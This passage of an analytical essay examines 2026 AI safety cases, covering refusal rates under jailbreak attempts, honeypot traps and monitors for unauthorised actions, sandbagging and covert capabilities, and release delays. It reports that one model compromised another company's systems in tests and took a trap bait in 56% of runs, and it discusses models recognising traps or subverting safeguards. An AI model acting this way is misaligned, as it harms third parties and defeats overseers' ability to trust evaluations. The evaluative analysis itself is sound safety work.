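Once a developer accepts that a model has a dangerous capability, it has to base its case for release on safeguards. OpenAI's case for Astra covers severe harm from criminals using the model and from the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. To prevent criminal use, OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds classifiers (programs that check requests and answers), and initially limits advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. To prevent unauthorised actions, it relies on training and on monitors that can stop the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the release on 3 September, calls Astra the company's first model to reach the Critical level and points to these strengthened protections. Anthropic makes a similar argument for Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2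 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says those safeguards allow the company to offer the model to everyone.

Evidence about safeguards has many of the same weaknesses as evidence of inability. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request had the same independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of at least one success. The attacker would still have to get past the classifiers and account checks, so this isn't the chance of a successful attack. But a refusal rate, like a low test score, is weak evidence of what someone who can keep trying could achieve.

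OpenAI also set traps based on the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents had compromised another company's systems during a test. GPT-5.6 Sol took the bait in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. This result is evidence about what Astra chooses to do, but a model that recognised the trap could equally have produced it. The argument therefore needs a side-claim that Astra did not recognise the trap, much like the one about sandbagging.

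Such a case still needs inability claims. As in any control argument, the developer has to claim that neither the attackers nor the model can get past the safeguards. It also has to claim that the model falls short of the next threshold, CB-2. ASL-3 is meant to withstand sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Protections at that level may be too weak for a model that could replace weapons experts, because attackers would have reason to put far more effort into stealing or jailbreaking it. The claim that the model is below CB-2 therefore helps justify the safeguards chosen for CB-1.

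Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* combines an inability claim with claims about safeguards. The first of its eight main claims about misaligned models is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claims 5 and 6 are that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, and it has the same role as C3.x in the cyber template. Mythos 5.2 weakened the first claim because it showed stronger covert capabilities than earlier models. Anthropic kept its conclusions because it thinks the remaining evidence is more than enough. thezvi likes the practice of reporting only what has changed since the last report, but fears that it lets a company dismiss each small change until the original argument no longer holds.

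### Holding a model back

Safeguards may not be good enough either. In the cost example, suppose they prevent only 80% of the damage. A model with a 95% chance of being capable still causes expected damage of 0.95 × 0.2 × $980 million, or about $186 million. The developer should delay the release if waiting costs less than that.

Companies have started to delay training and release. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back parts of Astra's training and release for several weeks, and later postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier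 before using it for research on more capable ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as proactive, not a response to an incident.

A model kept inside the company still needs a safety case. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house doesn't eliminate the risks, Exame reports.

### A passing stage?

Some evidence suggests that inability arguments are temporary. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move on to arguments from control and trustworthiness as models improve, and Barrett and colleagues expect true inability cases to become impossible for the most capable models. OpenAI's framework has no cyber level above Critical, so there is no higher cyber threshold that the company could argue Astra falls below. The AI Security Institute thinks its template works for systems with low enough capabilities and expects "medium-capability" cases to need safeguards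 as well.

Yet the institute also expects those later cases to "usually rely on some claims about inability", and practice in 2026 supports this. Anthropic gave up the inability claim for CB-1 and now has to defend the one for CB-2. It also denies that Mythos 5.2 can run cyber operations "completely and autonomously", and thezvi asks again what result would have changed the company's mind. Each time a model crosses a threshold, more of the safety case depends on the claim that it has not crossed the next one.

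The two views conflict less than they seem to. Once a model crosses a threshold that matters, inability is no longer a sufficient reason to release it, but the new argument for release still relies on inability as a premise. That premise is harder to support than the old one. In 2024, tasks that a professional would find easy were enough to show that a model couldn't help a data analyst, whereas ruling out CB-2 takes experts whose own judgement is part of the measurement. For systems that may deceive their testers, which the institute calls "high-capability" cases, developers would have to show that the model can't subvert its safeguards. DeepMind tried to show something similar for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the reviewers mostly found its evidence weak.
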